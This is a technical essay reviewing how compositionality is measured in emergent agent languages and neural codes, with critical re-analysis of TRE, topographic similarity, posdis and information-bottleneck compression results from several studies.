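Topographic similarity can be low even if every input has its own code. For example, a code might be a pair of numbers, with 0 or 10 for the colour and 0 or 1 for the shape. An additive model fits this code perfectly, but changing only the colour moves the code ten times as far as changing only the shape. With two colours and two shapes, the Pearson correlation between the L1 distances of the inputs and those of the codes is 0.58, whereas it would be 1 if both attributes contributed equally.

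### Compositionality during training: the Color MNIST study

Andreas first used TRE to follow a network through training. The information bottleneck theory holds that deep networks first fit their data and then enter a compression phase, in which their internal codes lose information about the input. Andreas wanted to test whether compression makes these codes compositional by keeping the attributes that matter for a decision and discarding the rest.

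The experiment uses Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that vary in digit, digit colour, background colour and stroke. In each trial, the network receives two examples of a concept, such as "green with heavy stroke", and predicts whether a third image is another example. It encodes each image as a vector of 64 numbers. It then adds the vectors of the two examples, multiplies the sum by a matrix and applies tanh, a function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The result, θ, acts as a classifier for the concept, and the network's prediction depends on the dot product of θ with the third image's vector. These classifiers are the codes under study, and the derivation of each is either one attribute or a pair of attributes.

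The training set had 9,000 triplets of images, half of them positive, and the validation set had 500. Over ten runs, the average validation accuracy was 75.2%. A perfect score wasn't possible because two examples often fit more than one concept. During training, Andreas computed TRE on the validation set, with addition as the composition rule and cosine distance as the error. He also estimated the mutual information between θ and the input, which measures in bits how much θ reveals about which images the network saw.

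Both quantities started low, rose, and then fell together. Their correlation was 0.70 (p < 10⁻¹⁰) across all ten runs and 0.71 (p < 10⁻⁸) in the second phase alone, which he counted from when the information peaked. These p-values look too small, because ten independent values with a correlation of 0.70 would give a p-value of about 0.02. The calculation must use many points from each run, and points from the same run aren't independent.

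Andreas describes the results as consistent with the hypothesis that compression goes along with the discovery of compositional codes. That is fair, but there are simpler explanations. Early in training, the network gives nearly the same code to everything, and a constant code trivially has low information and low TRE. Many trials share a concept but use different example images, so the network produces several codes for "green with heavy stroke", while the additive model can predict only one. If those codes move closer together in the second phase, TRE will tend to fall even if the relation between the codes for "green" and "green with heavy stroke" stays the same. Discarding irrelevant details of the images would have this effect.

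### The dispute over information and compression

The information estimate also has problems. Andreas followed the method of *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the study that made the two phases famous, and he refers readers to a critique by Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). They point out that if a network has continuous activations and adds no noise, the true mutual information between its input and its code is generally infinite. The 2017 method gets a finite number by sorting each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The network doesn't use these bins, and different bins give different estimates.

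Saxe and colleagues show with a single tanh unit how binning can create a compression phase. When the unit's weight is small, its activations stay near zero and occupy few bins, so the estimate is low. As the weight grows, the activations spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all activations are close to −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the estimate keeps rising. They found the same contrast in full networks, and also that networks could generalize without compressing.

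This applies directly to the Color MNIST study, because θ is the output of a tanh. Sample size is a further problem. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that about 800 examples are enough for a reliable estimate of this type with up to 7 binary units, and 10,000 are enough for about 10. Andreas had 500 examples and 64 units with many possible values. If all 500 codes fall into different combinations of bins, the estimate is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, whatever the true value. A lower estimate means that some examples share a combination. The estimate therefore mostly measures how much the codes cluster, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, also links apparent compression to clustering.

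Researchers still disagree about whether compression is real. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) accepts that the true value of the information is infinite but finds compression with estimators that adapt to the network's activity. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defends the two phases and cites work that estimated the information with a separate generative network and found a short rise followed by a longer fall. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculates the information exactly by using networks whose activations take a limited set of values. Among hidden layers with tanh, only the last showed compression.

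Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with on-off units and measured layers that were mostly small enough for reliable estimates. Compression was common, but whether it went with higher or lower accuracy depended on the task and the architecture. The rank correlation between the information left in a layer and validation accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

Andreas's finding that TRE falls as the codes bunch together doesn't depend on who is right about the two phases. TRE could fall because the network finds reusable parts or because codes for the same concept converge. One could separate these explanations by averaging the codes for each concept before fitting the additive model. If the error of that fit also fell during the second phase, and fell further than it does with shuffled attributes, that would be much better evidence that the codes were becoming compositional.

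## One hundred pairs of communicating agents

If a speaker builds its messages from reusable parts, a listener should be able to understand messages about scenes neither agent saw in training. Many researchers gave this as a reason to want compositional messages. Andreas tested this by training 100 speaker-listener pairs from different random starts and comparing the TRE of each pair's messages with the reward the pair earned on familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

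### The game

The speaker sees two objects with two attributes each, such as a red circle and a blue star. It sends four symbols from a vocabulary of 16, which allows 65,536 different messages. The listener receives only the message and has to reconstruct both objects. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the listener gets both objects right and partial credit if it gets only some attributes right.

Both agents are recurrent networks with 256 hidden units. Because the symbols are discrete, no gradient can flow from the listener through the message to the speaker, so Andreas used a policy gradient. The agents sample their outputs, and the training rule makes an output more likely if its reward was above the running average and less likely if it was below. Each pair trained for 500 steps of 256 games.

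In every run, a third of the possible scenes never appeared in training. Each scene is a pair of objects, so a red circle that never appeared next to a blue star in training would usually still have appeared next to another object.

### Why addition isn't enough

An additive model predicts the same message for a green square with a blue triangle as for a green triangle with a blue square, because it adds up the same four terms for both. If a speaker sends a different message for each scene, the model gets at least one of them wrong, however regular the messages are.

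The rule Aθ + Bθ′ avoids this by applying different matrices to the first and second part. For the green square and blue triangle, it gives

A(A·green + B·square) + B(A·blue + B·triangle)
= A²·green + AB·square + BA·blue + B²·triangle.

Swapping the two shapes changes the prediction by (A − B)B(square − triangle), up to sign. This is zero when A and B are equal, as in plain addition, but can be nonzero otherwise.

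For example, a speaker might send "gsbt" for the first scene and "gtbs" for the second. The model can store each colour's symbol in position 1 and each shape's symbol in position 3. A keeps whatever is in positions 1 and 2 and deletes the rest. B moves position 1 to 3, position 2 to 4 and position 3 to 2. For the green square, A keeps "g" in position 1 and B moves "s" to position 2, which gives "gs". The blue triangle likewise becomes "bt". When the rule joins the two objects, A leaves "gs" in place and B moves "bt" to positions 3 and 4, which gives "gsbt". The same matrices give "gtbs" for the second scene.

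### Lower error, smaller gap, lower reward

Andreas measured generalization error as the reward on training scenes minus the reward on held-out scenes. Pairs with lower TRE had lower generalization error (r = 0.50, p < 10⁻⁶), as expected if compositional messages help with new scenes. But pairs with lower TRE also earned lower rewards (r = 0.57, p < 10⁻⁹). Each run contributes one point, and the p-values match those for 100 independent points.

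Andreas attributes the second correlation largely to trivial strategies. A speaker that always sends "jjjj" has a TRE of zero, as does any constant code. Its listener learns nothing about the scene, so its best option is to repeat the guess that earns the most partial credit. That guess is about as good on held-out scenes as on training scenes, so the generalization gap is also close to zero.

This pair might earn 0.3 on both training and held-out scenes, while a pair that communicates might earn 0.8 in training and 0.6 on held-out scenes, with messages that the model can't fit exactly. The first pair would have the lower TRE, the smaller gap between training and held-out rewards, and the lower reward. This is the pattern Andreas found, yet the first pair's messages are useless on any scene. Speakers that send only a few different messages would produce a weaker version of the same pattern.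 A small gap therefore can't count as good generalization unless the pair also does well in training.

Andreas repeated the analysis on the runs in which the agents earned more than 0.5 on held-out scenes. TRE still rose with the gap (r = 0.60, p < 0.001) and with reward (r = 0.38, p < 0.05). One can work out how much of the first correlation differences in reward could explain. If g is the correlation between reward and gap, which Andreas doesn't report, the correlation between TRE and gap with reward held constant is

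(0.60 − 0.38g) / √((1 − 0.38²)(1 − g²)).

This figure is at least 0.50 whatever g is. Across all 100 runs, the equivalent figure would be zero if g were about 0.88. So low rewards might explain the smaller gaps in the full sample, but they can't fully explain the gaps among the successful runs, at least if the relationships are linear.

Reward only roughly measures how informative the messages are. A speaker that describes one object perfectly might earn the same reward as a speaker that describes both objects badly. It would be better to hold constant the number of different messages each speaker sends, or how much its messages reveal about the scene.

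### Two languages with similar rewards

Andreas also searched the runs for languages with either high or low TRE that did well on held-out scenes. He gives messages from two of them and concludes that low TRE is not necessary for good generalization.

| Scene | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle, blue triangle | jjjj | jeoo |
| red circle, blue star | oppp | jjjj |
| red circle, blue circle | oopp | jjjj |
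| red circle, blue square | oopp | jjjb |
| red square, blue triangle | jjjj | jbjj |
| red square, blue star | oooo | jbjj |
| red square, blue circle | oooo | jbbb |
| red square, blue square | oooo | jbbb |
| TRE | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| Training reward | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Held-out reward | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Language B has some visible structure. When the first object is a red square, the message starts with "jb", followed by "jj" if the second object is a blue triangle or star and "bb" if it is a blue circle or square. But Language B has only five messages for these eight scenes, and Language A has four, so neither listener can reconstruct all of them. Both pairs also earn over a fifth less reward on held-out scenes than in training, so "good generalization" overstates their performance.

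The TRE of 4.30 is hard to reconcile with the method. A model that sets every primitive to zero misses one symbol in each of the four positions, so its error is exactly 4 for any message, and the best fit can't be worse than that. Either gradient descent stopped short of the best fit, or the calculation differed from the paper's description. If the scale is as described, the fitted model captured no structure in Language A and reduced the error for Language B by only about a quarter. In that case, the example shows that a little structure made no difference to these agents, but it doesn't show what effect a lot of structure would have.

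### Generalization with entangled messages

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, cites Andreas among several reports that agents can generalize without compositional messages. Another of these reports, *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020), provides much better evidence. Its listener reconstructs a single object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. Chaabouni and colleagues held out a random 10% of the objects and analysed only runs with more than 99.9% training accuracy. This cutoff rules out uninformative speakers, because a listener can't reconstruct nearly every object from messages that hardly vary.

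They didn't use TRE. They used topographic similarity and two new measures, the first of which is positional disentanglement, or posdis. For each position in the message, posdis compares the two attributes that the symbol there reveals most about:

(I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)) / H(s).

I(s; a₁) is the highest mutual information between the symbol and any attribute, I(s; a₂) is the second highest, and H(s) is the symbol's entropy, which measures how much it varies. Posdis is the average over positions. It equals 1 if each symbol depends on a single attribute, as when the first symbol gives only the colour and the second only the shape. The other measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis), uses how often each symbol occurs, regardless of position.

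At least one of the three measures correlated with accuracy on held-out objects at p < 0.01 in only 4 of 141 settings, which is about what chance would give. This is weaker evidence against a relationship than it seems, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to be about 0.8 to reach that threshold. Accuracy also varied little within some settings. Agents trained on objects with two attributes, each with ten values, scored 0 on held-out objects, while those with very large sets of objects were almost always right.

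Individual languages show more convincingly that agents can generalize without a high posdis score. With two attributes of 100 values each, languages with over 98% accuracy on held-out objects had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Chaabouni and colleagues examined two that exceeded 99% by shuffling symbols between messages and checking what the listener could still recover. In the language with a posdis of 0.70, the listener could recover the first attribute from the third symbol alone 89% of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol alone 68% of the time. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities. In the language with a posdis of 0.05, the listener could not recover either attribute from any single symbol more than 8% of the time, and depended on combinations of symbols instead.

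High posdis did predict generalization. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90% reached an accuracy above 80% on held-out objects, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topographic similarity. Posdis also predicted how well new listeners generalized when they had to learn an existing language. Among speakers whose original listeners generalized well, its rank correlation with new listeners' held-out accuracy was 0.80 for listeners of the same design and 0.50 for a simpler feed-forward network. The original listener learns alongside its speaker and can adapt to an irregular code as it develops, but a new listener has to learn the finished code.

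*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, attributes the missing correlation to topographic similarity, which penalises synonyms. It argues that compositional structure does help agents generalize once researchers allow for such variation. That may be right, but flaws in topographic similarity can't explain why posdis and bosdis didn't correlate with accuracy either.

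A more recent result also fits the view that posdis isn't necessary. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a single sender reached 87.1% on held-out cases, although only 7 of 20 runs produced a language that counted as compositional by posdis. If 87.1% is the average over all 20 runs, the other 13 must have averaged at least 80%, even if the 7 scored 100%.

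### Languages that suit a task

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argue against expecting a general relationship, because the best language depends on the task. They wrote the messages themselves and trained only the listener, so they didn't need TRE or any other measure of compositionality. They called a language compositional if each symbol stood for one input value, independently of the other symbols.

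The inputs are pairs of numbers with 31 possible values each. One language sends the pair as it is. The other sends the difference and the sum, wrapping around at 31 as a clock does at 12, so (5, 3) becomes (2, 8). Each symbol in the second language depends on both numbers. Kharitonov and Baroni trained listeners to output either the original pair or the difference and sum, and tested them on a random fifth of the inputs. The accuracies for one type of recurrent network were:

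| Language | Output: original pair | Output: difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Difference and sum | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The "non-compositional" language is much better for the second task, but it has one symbol for each value the listener must output, so it is perfectly compositional with respect to differences and sums. If the oracle supplied differences and sums as the primitives, concatenation would fit the messages with a TRE of zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language should separate the quantities its listener needs, but only weak evidence that listeners can do without separation.

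*Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) raises the same question about whose concepts count. It describes transformations of compositional grammars that networks learn easily but people don't, and suggests that current measures test for the human kind of compositionality. An entangled language with a posdis of 0.05 might therefore have a structure that the listener can use but posdis can't detect.

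Kharitonov and Baroni also suggest that researchers might drop compositionality as a goal and aim for languages that agents can learn quickly and generalize from. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, reply that the same features of the world matter for many tasks. A word for water is more useful than a word for "water and the wind is blowing", because water is relevant in many situations where the wind isn't blowing.

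### Which combinations to hold out

Auersperger and Pecina object mainly to the choice of test data. With 100 values per attribute and a random 10% of pairs held out, each value appears in training with about 90 different partners. This may let agents succeed without separating the attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues had found that the variety of partners matters. They drew 10,000 pairs from sets with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, always training on 90% of the pairs. Accuracy on the rest fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8% as the number of values grew.

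In Auersperger and Pecina's version, the value 0 appears in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agents also train on 90% of the pairs without a 0. One test uses the remaining 10%, and a harder one uses the other 196 pairs with a 0. This resembles Evans's proposal to teach a speaker a new name in one sentence and then try it in others.

They compared the original agents with agents that use a modified attention mechanism, a design that had already done well on tests of new combinations. They measured the messages with posdis, bosdis and topographic similarity. These are the averages over 20 runs of each design:

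| | Original agents | Modified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, pairs without 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, pairs with 0 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |

No run with low posdis and topographic similarity did well on the pairs with a 0, but many runs with high scores also failed on them. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues found.

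The design of the agents changed along with the messages, so "necessary" is too strong. Auersperger and Pecina separately trained the original listener on hand-written, perfectly regular messages. It reached 44% on the pairs with a 0, compared with 100% for the modified listener. Reducing its hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised this to 81%. So the original listener struggles with a rare value even when the language is compositional, and its failure in the full game may have little to do with the speaker's messages. To separate the two causes, one could train modified listeners on entangled languages and test them on the pairs with a 0.

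Still, the experiment shows that a random split can miss large failures to generalize, since the original agents scored 91% on one set of new pairs and 0% on another. In Andreas's game, the held-out scenes were also a subset of all the pairings, and he describes nothing that made any attribute rare. We therefore can't infer from his results how well agents with a low-TRE language would communicate about an attribute they had seen only two or three times.

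### New concepts that are more specific or more general

The kind of new concept matters too. In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025), a speaker described a set of ten objects, which a listener had to tell apart from ten distractors. In one condition, the agents trained on more general concepts, such as "blue" or "circle", and then had to communicate fully specific ones, such as "small blue circle". In the other, they trained on specific concepts and then had to communicate concepts with a single attribute.

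Accuracy was 82–96% on the new specific concepts and 63–84% on the new general ones, where guessing would give 50%. Topographic similarity, the measure of compositionality, was higher for messages about new specific concepts than for those in training, but fell almost to zero for new general concepts. Between 74% and 100% of the different messages speakers sent about new general concepts had already occurred in training, compared with 44–66% for new specific ones. Kobrock and colleagues conclude that agents combine familiar symbols to describe more specific concepts and reuse whole messages for more general ones.

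The first half of that conclusion is plausible, and their reading of individual messages supports it. The near-zero score is less informative because concepts with one attribute can differ in only a couple of ways, so the distances between them hardly vary and there is little for topographic similarity to correlate with.

Speakers may also have already expressed some of the "new" general meanings during training. If none of the distractors is a circle, a speaker can describe small blue circles with a message that just means "circle". Kobrock and colleagues suggest this themselves, and it would make reuse an easy solution. They also argue that agents can't rely on composition to express a single attribute, but English speakers get from "blue circle" to "circle" by leaving out a word. To test for this, one could fit a compositional model to the training messages and check whether the part it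 assigns to "circle" matches the message the speaker later sends for circles in general.

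## Nine hand-built languages with a known structure

A trained agent's language can score low on a measure of compositionality either because the language is irregular or because the measure missed its structure, and we can't tell which without already knowing the structure. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Tomasz Korbak, Julian Zubek and Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi therefore wrote nine languages by hand instead of using trained agents, and tested how well seven measures, including TRE, identified the regular ones.

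### Trivial and non-trivial composition

In most reference games, "blue circle" means the things that are both blue and circles. Korbak and colleagues call a language trivially compositional if the meaning of every message is an intersection like this. Human languages also combine meanings in other ways. A good cook isn't someone who is good and also a cook, and "good" adds something different to "cook" than to "climber". A language is non-trivially compositional if the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole in some more complicated way.

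The main set of objects has 25 colours and 25 shapes, which makes 625 combinations. These messages come from a smaller version with five of each:

| Language | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square | Green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | hf | hi | jf | ji |
| Order-sensitive | dd | da | cd | ca |
| Entangled | ii | jd | dd | if |
| Rotated | di | ef | bf | dh |
| Diagonal | dd | jj | jd | hj |
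| Holistic | ia | hj | gc | hg |
| Random | fj | eg | bh | hf |

The trivial language has a separate letter for every colour and every shape. The order-sensitive language uses the same letters for both, so "d" means blue in the first position and square in the second. The entangled language applies Kharitonov and Baroni's code of differences and sums to colours and shapes numbered from zero. The rotated language uses nearly the same arithmetic with a different assignment of letters. In the diagonal language, the first letter gives the sum of the colour and shape numbers, and the second distinguishes objects with the same sum.

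The last two rows are unstructured baselines. The holistic language gives each object its own arbitrary pair of letters. The random language draws every letter separately, so two objects can get the same message. In the printed example, the gold square and the red rectangle both get "fb".

Two more languages need different inputs. In the context-sensitive language, the speaker's input also includes which attributes matter. For a blue square, the speaker sends "e" if only colour matters, "c" if only shape matters and "ec" if both do. In the negation language, objects have only two shapes. A box is "x" and a circle is "!x", or "not a box", so a blue box is "ax" and a blue circle is "a!x".

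The line between trivial and non-trivial compositionality depends on what the letters are allowed to mean. In the entangled language, the first "i" of "ii" picks out the objects whose colour and shape have the same number, and the second picks out those whose numbers add up to zero. Only the blue square is in both sets, so "ii" means an intersection. Even the holistic language's messages mean intersections if "h" in the first position means "any object whose message starts with h". The definition separates the nine languages only if the parts have to mean things like "blue" and "circle".

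### Measures that expect one symbol per concept

Most of the rival measures build in that expectation. For topographic similarity, Korbak and colleagues compute

ρ(L_D(d, d′), L_m(f(d), f(d′)))

over pairs of derivations d and d′. L_D is the number of attributes in which the two objects differ. L_m is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other, and ρ is a rank correlation.

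On the full five-by-five examples, this formula gives 1 for the trivial and order-sensitive languages, 0.10 for the diagonal one and 0.02 for the holistic one. It gives −0.35 for the entangled and rotated languages, which are perfectly regular but score well below the arbitrary holistic one. In these two languages, two blue objects differ in both sum and difference, so their messages never have the same letter in the same position. Only objects that differ in both colour and shape can have a matching letter.

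The posdis measure of Chaabouni and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it measures how much more each letter reveals about one attribute than about any other. In the entangled, rotated and diagonal languages, each letter reveals exactly as much about colour as about shape, so posdis is zero. Bosdis, the version that ignores position, is also zero for the order-sensitive language, because the number of times "d" occurs depends equally on colour and shape.

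Korbak and colleagues also tested context independence, conflict count and generalisation. Context independence measures how reliably a concept and the symbol most strongly associated with it occur together. Conflict count assumes that each position is reserved for one attribute and counts the exceptions. It is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive languages, where the number of symbols doesn't match the number of attributes. To measure generalisation, they trained a recurrent network on 80% of the messages to recover the corresponding objects, then tested it on the rest.

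TRE was the only measure that gave high scores to all six non-trivial languages and low scores to the holistic and random ones. Apart from generalisation, the other measures detected compositionality in at most the simplest cases, such as negation and word order. Generalisation was low for every non-trivial language except the order-sensitive one. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiving network may have lacked the capacity to learn the others. A simpler possible explanation for negation is that, with two shapes, each colour appears in only two objects, so a network tested on one of those objects has seen that colour at most once in training.

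### Why the linear rule and addition scored alike

The version of TRE in this experiment differs from the one Andreas used for messages. The fitted model gives every letter a score in each position and converts the scores into probabilities. The error is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct letter. The model only has to score the correct letter higher than the others, because multiplying all the scores by a large number then brings the error close to zero. It doesn't have to reproduce the message as a list of ones and zeros.

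The main experiment uses a linear rule like Andreas's, s * t = As + Bt, except that the matrices A and B can also change one letter into another. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues try plain addition, s + t, and find that it performs about as well.

They don't explain why, but it follows from the derivations. The colour always comes first and the shape second, so A only ever multiplies colour vectors and B only ever multiplies shape vectors. For any A, B and vectors, one can replace the vector for blue with A·blue, the vector for circle with B·circle, and so on, then add the new vectors and get the same predictions. Addition with free vectors can therefore do everything the linear rule can, apart from a small effect of the penalty on large parameters used in fitting.

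The same argument applies to the context-sensitive language. Its derivations are nested, as in (context, (colour, shape)), but each concept still has a single slot. The model predicts A·context + BA·colour + B²·shape, which is again a sum of three free vectors. In Andreas's scenes with two objects, by contrast, "red" could belong to either object, so the matrices had to distinguish the two.

This makes some of TRE's successes less impressive than they sound. Addition fits the order-sensitive language perfectly, even though s + t and t + s are the same. The vector for "blue" can put a "d" in the first position and the vector for "square" can put one in the second, so the rule never has to distinguish the two orders. Korbak and colleagues nonetheless count the language as non-trivial, on the grounds that it requires a rule in which order matters. A better test would let the same concept appear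 in either slot.

The negation language has a similar problem. The derivation of "a!x" is (blue, circle), so the model can store "!x" as a single label for circles without representing "!" as reversing the meaning of "x". A test of that reversal would need a derivation such as (blue, (not, box)), with other shapes or colours to which "not" also applies. Andreas and Klein's fitted operator for "not" tested negation much more directly.

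### Sums and differences

The entangled language is a more interesting success, since each letter depends on both colour and shape. Call the colour's number d₁ and the shape's number d₂, and suppose each possible difference has its own letter. An additive model can give the letter for difference s the score

s(d₁ − d₂) − s²/2.

This counts as additive because it is the sum of s·d₁, which depends only on the colour, and −s·d₂ − s²/2, which depends only on the shape. It also equals −(s − (d₁ − d₂))²/2 plus a term that is the same for every letter, so it is highest when s is the true difference. With d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 1, for example, the scores for differences of 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The cross-entropy is at most about 0.92 with scores of this form. Multiplying every score by 10 lowers it to about 0.013 or less.

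The same trick works for sums, so it also works for the rotated language and the first letter of the diagonal language. The diagonal language's second letter gives the smaller of two numbers, one determined by the colour and the other by the shape. An additive model can handle this by heavily penalising any letter above either number and giving the highest remaining letter the best score.

This result depends on using cross-entropy. Suppose we instead compare fitted counts with one-hot codes under L1, as Andreas does. For any two colours and any two shapes, an additive model's prediction for the first colour with the first shape plus its prediction for the second colour with the second shape must equal the sum of its other two predictions. In the entangled language, objects that share a colour or a shape never share a first letter, so no letter appears on both sides of this equation. The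 two sides therefore differ by a total of 4 for the actual codes, which means the four predictions must have an average error of at least 1. A model that sets every vector to zero also has an error of 1 for each letter, so no additive model can do better than that under L1.

One choice of distance gives the entangled language nearly the best possible score, while the other gives it the worst score a best-fitting model can have. Korbak and colleagues show that their version of TRE detects this language's compositionality, but other versions may not.

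### What happens when the numbers wrap around

Even with cross-entropy, a small change to the language defeats addition. Korbak and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but one can derive it from their definitions. Let there be n colours and n shapes, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and let the letter be

y = (d₁ − d₂) mod n,

so that the numbers wrap around. A difference of −1 now gets the same letter as a difference of n − 1.

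An additive model gives letter s the score uₛ(d₁) + vₛ(d₂). Compare the correct letter y with the letter t places further round the circle. The advantage of the correct letter is

Dₜ = u_y(d₁) − u_{y+t}(d₁) + v_y(d₂) − v_{y+t}(d₂),

where y + t also wraps around. If we keep the colour fixed and go through all n shapes, y takes every value exactly once, and so does y + t. The two u terms therefore have the same total and cancel. If we keep the shape fixed and go through the colours, the v terms cancel in the same way. Over all n² objects, the average of Dₜ is zero for every shift t.

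The cross-entropy for a single object is ln Σ exp(−Dₜ), where the sum runs over all n shifts, including the zero shift. This is a convex function of the advantages. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the value of the function at the average, so

mean cross-entropy ≥ ln Σ exp(0) = ln n.

A model that gives all n letters the same probability also has a cross-entropy of ln n, so no additive model can beat chance on this language, however large its vectors are. With n = 25, an additive model's error is at least 3.22 per letter. The linear rule As + Bt has the same limit, because addition can produce every prediction the linear rule can.

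In the smallest case, with two colours and two shapes, the letter depends only on whether the two numbers are equal. This is the familiar "exclusive or", which no weighted sum can compute.

It therefore matters which version of the entangled language Korbak and colleagues tested. Their formulas take the difference and the sum modulo 10, and the printed five-by-five example follows them, with a difference of −1 becoming 9. With five colours and five shapes, the differences run only from −4 to 4 and the sums from 0 to 8. No two differences share a letter, and no two sums do, so the example has no wraparound in the sense that matters here.

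With 25 colours and 25 shapes, a modulus of 10 would allow at most 100 messages for 625 objects, so the main experiment must have used a larger one. A modulus of 25 would have left TRE at chance, but the language scored high on TRE. The most natural guess is 50, since the example's modulus equals the number of colours plus the number of shapes. With 50, each difference would keep its own letter. Anyone can check the modulus by rerunning the main experiment with the command given in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality*, Ecosyste.ms' listing of the released code.

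The wraparound language is as systematic as the one they probably tested, since anyone who knows its rule can produce any message from the two numbers alone. A low TRE score under a linear rule is therefore not good evidence that a language is holistic, because the two numbers may combine in a way that a linear rule can't express.

### A rule that fits everything

The obvious response is to use a more powerful composition rule. Korbak and colleagues tried a two-layer neural network,

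s * t = W₂ tanh(W₁₁s + W₁₂t + b₁) + b₂,

with 50 hidden units. It also fitted the random and holistic languages, so a low error no longer distinguished a regular language from an arbitrary one. This is the practical form of Andreas's warning that an unrestricted rule can store the right answer for every pair of parts.

This is unsurprising given the number of parameters. With an alphabet of 25 letters and two positions, each vector has 50 entries. The network has 7,600 parameters and the 50 concepts have another 2,500, for a total of 10,100, while the whole language has only 1,250 letters. Addition also has more parameters than the language has letters, with 2,500, but it has to use the same contribution for "blue" with all 25 shapes, which makes exceptions much harder to memorise.

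The network also gave the context-sensitive language a low score. Addition can fit this language, so its complexity can't explain the score. "Context = shape" can raise the scores of all the shape letters in the first position, "context = colour" can do the same for the colour letters, and the particular shape and colour then decide which letter scores highest. Korbak and colleagues report that changing the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters or the length of training made no difference. Even so, the low score is most likely due to gradient descent settling on a poor solution when the network had to be applied twice, once to the inner pair and once to the whole.

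A linear rule can't fit the wraparound language, but a network that can fit it may also be able to memorise the holistic language. One solution is to fit the rule on some of the objects and measure its error on held-out combinations. The network should predict the missing messages if it has learned subtraction on a circle, but it can't if it has memorised arbitrary pairs. Korbak and colleagues hold out objects when they train a receiver, but they describe no such split for TRE.

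### Symbols that fuse several attributes

The messages so far have had roughly one letter per attribute, but real words often fuse several attributes into one symbol. The Spanish verb ending "-amos" marks first person, plural and present tense together, and no part of it marks the plural alone.

In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Miles Gilberti, Shane Storks and Huteng Dai study fusion in a reconstruction game modelled on verbs. One attribute has 42 values and represents the verb root. The others have far fewer values, such as two tenses and three persons. Messages are nine characters long and use an alphabet of only eight, so the agents can't give each root its own character. They have to build symbols from several characters, much as words are built from sounds.

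Topographic similarity can understate a language's regularity even when no symbols are fused. Gilberti and colleagues wrote their own artificial languages to calibrate their measures. A perfectly regular language that strings its symbols together scored 0.63, not 1, because unrelated symbols may share more or fewer characters by accident. A language with fused symbols scored 0.24, and a random one scored 0. The fused language was also harder to learn than the regular one. A listener needed about 29 passes through the data to exceed 99% accuracy, compared with about 5 for the regular language and more than 100 for the random one.

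The test for fusion merges each pair of attributes into one, recalculates topographic similarity, and keeps the highest score. For instance, tense and person become one attribute with six values. This raised the score by 0.18 in the artificial language with fused symbols. It lowered the score by 0.24 in the regular language, because merging two attributes that the messages encode separately discards real structure.

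The effects were much smaller in the languages that emerged between agents. In the game with 42 roots, two tenses and three persons, merging the best pair made almost no difference on average. Merging raised the score by 0.04 in a game with 42 roots and three attributes of two values each, and lowered it by 0.04 when each of three attributes had 16 values.

Gilberti and colleagues also report that tense and person were the best pair to merge in six of the eight languages from the first of these games. They compare this with human languages, which fuse grammatical attributes with each other far more often than with the root ("went", the past tense of "go", is an exception). Their explanation is that fusing tense and person raises the number of symbols needed only from five to six, whereas fusing a root with a tense raises it from 44 to 84.

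The explanation is sensible, but the measure is biased towards this pair. Two randomly chosen verbs nearly always differ in their root, so an attribute that merges root and tense nearly always differs too, and the distances lose almost all information about tense. Merging tense and person preserves some information about both. That pair would tend to score best even in a language with no fusion, so six out of eight is weak evidence. The gain of 0.04 in the other game is better evidence, since merging should lower the score for a language that expresses its attributes separately.

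A fitted model can also allow for fusion. The experimenter can replace the separate primitives for two tenses and three persons with six primitives, one for each combination, and see whether the error falls. The comparison needs care because every merger gives the model more freedom. If root, tense and person all merge, there are 252 primitives for 252 inputs, and the model fits any language perfectly.

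With cross-entropy, the model may not even need the merger. In a language that gives every coloured shape its own arbitrary symbol, "blue" can add 1 to the score of every symbol for something blue, and "circle" can add 1 to the score of every symbol for a circle. The symbol for the blue circle then gets 2, and every other symbol gets at most 1. Multiplying the scores by a large number brings the error as close to zero as one likes, although the language has no reusable parts. The holistic language that Korbak and colleagues tested avoids this problem only because its objects share letters.

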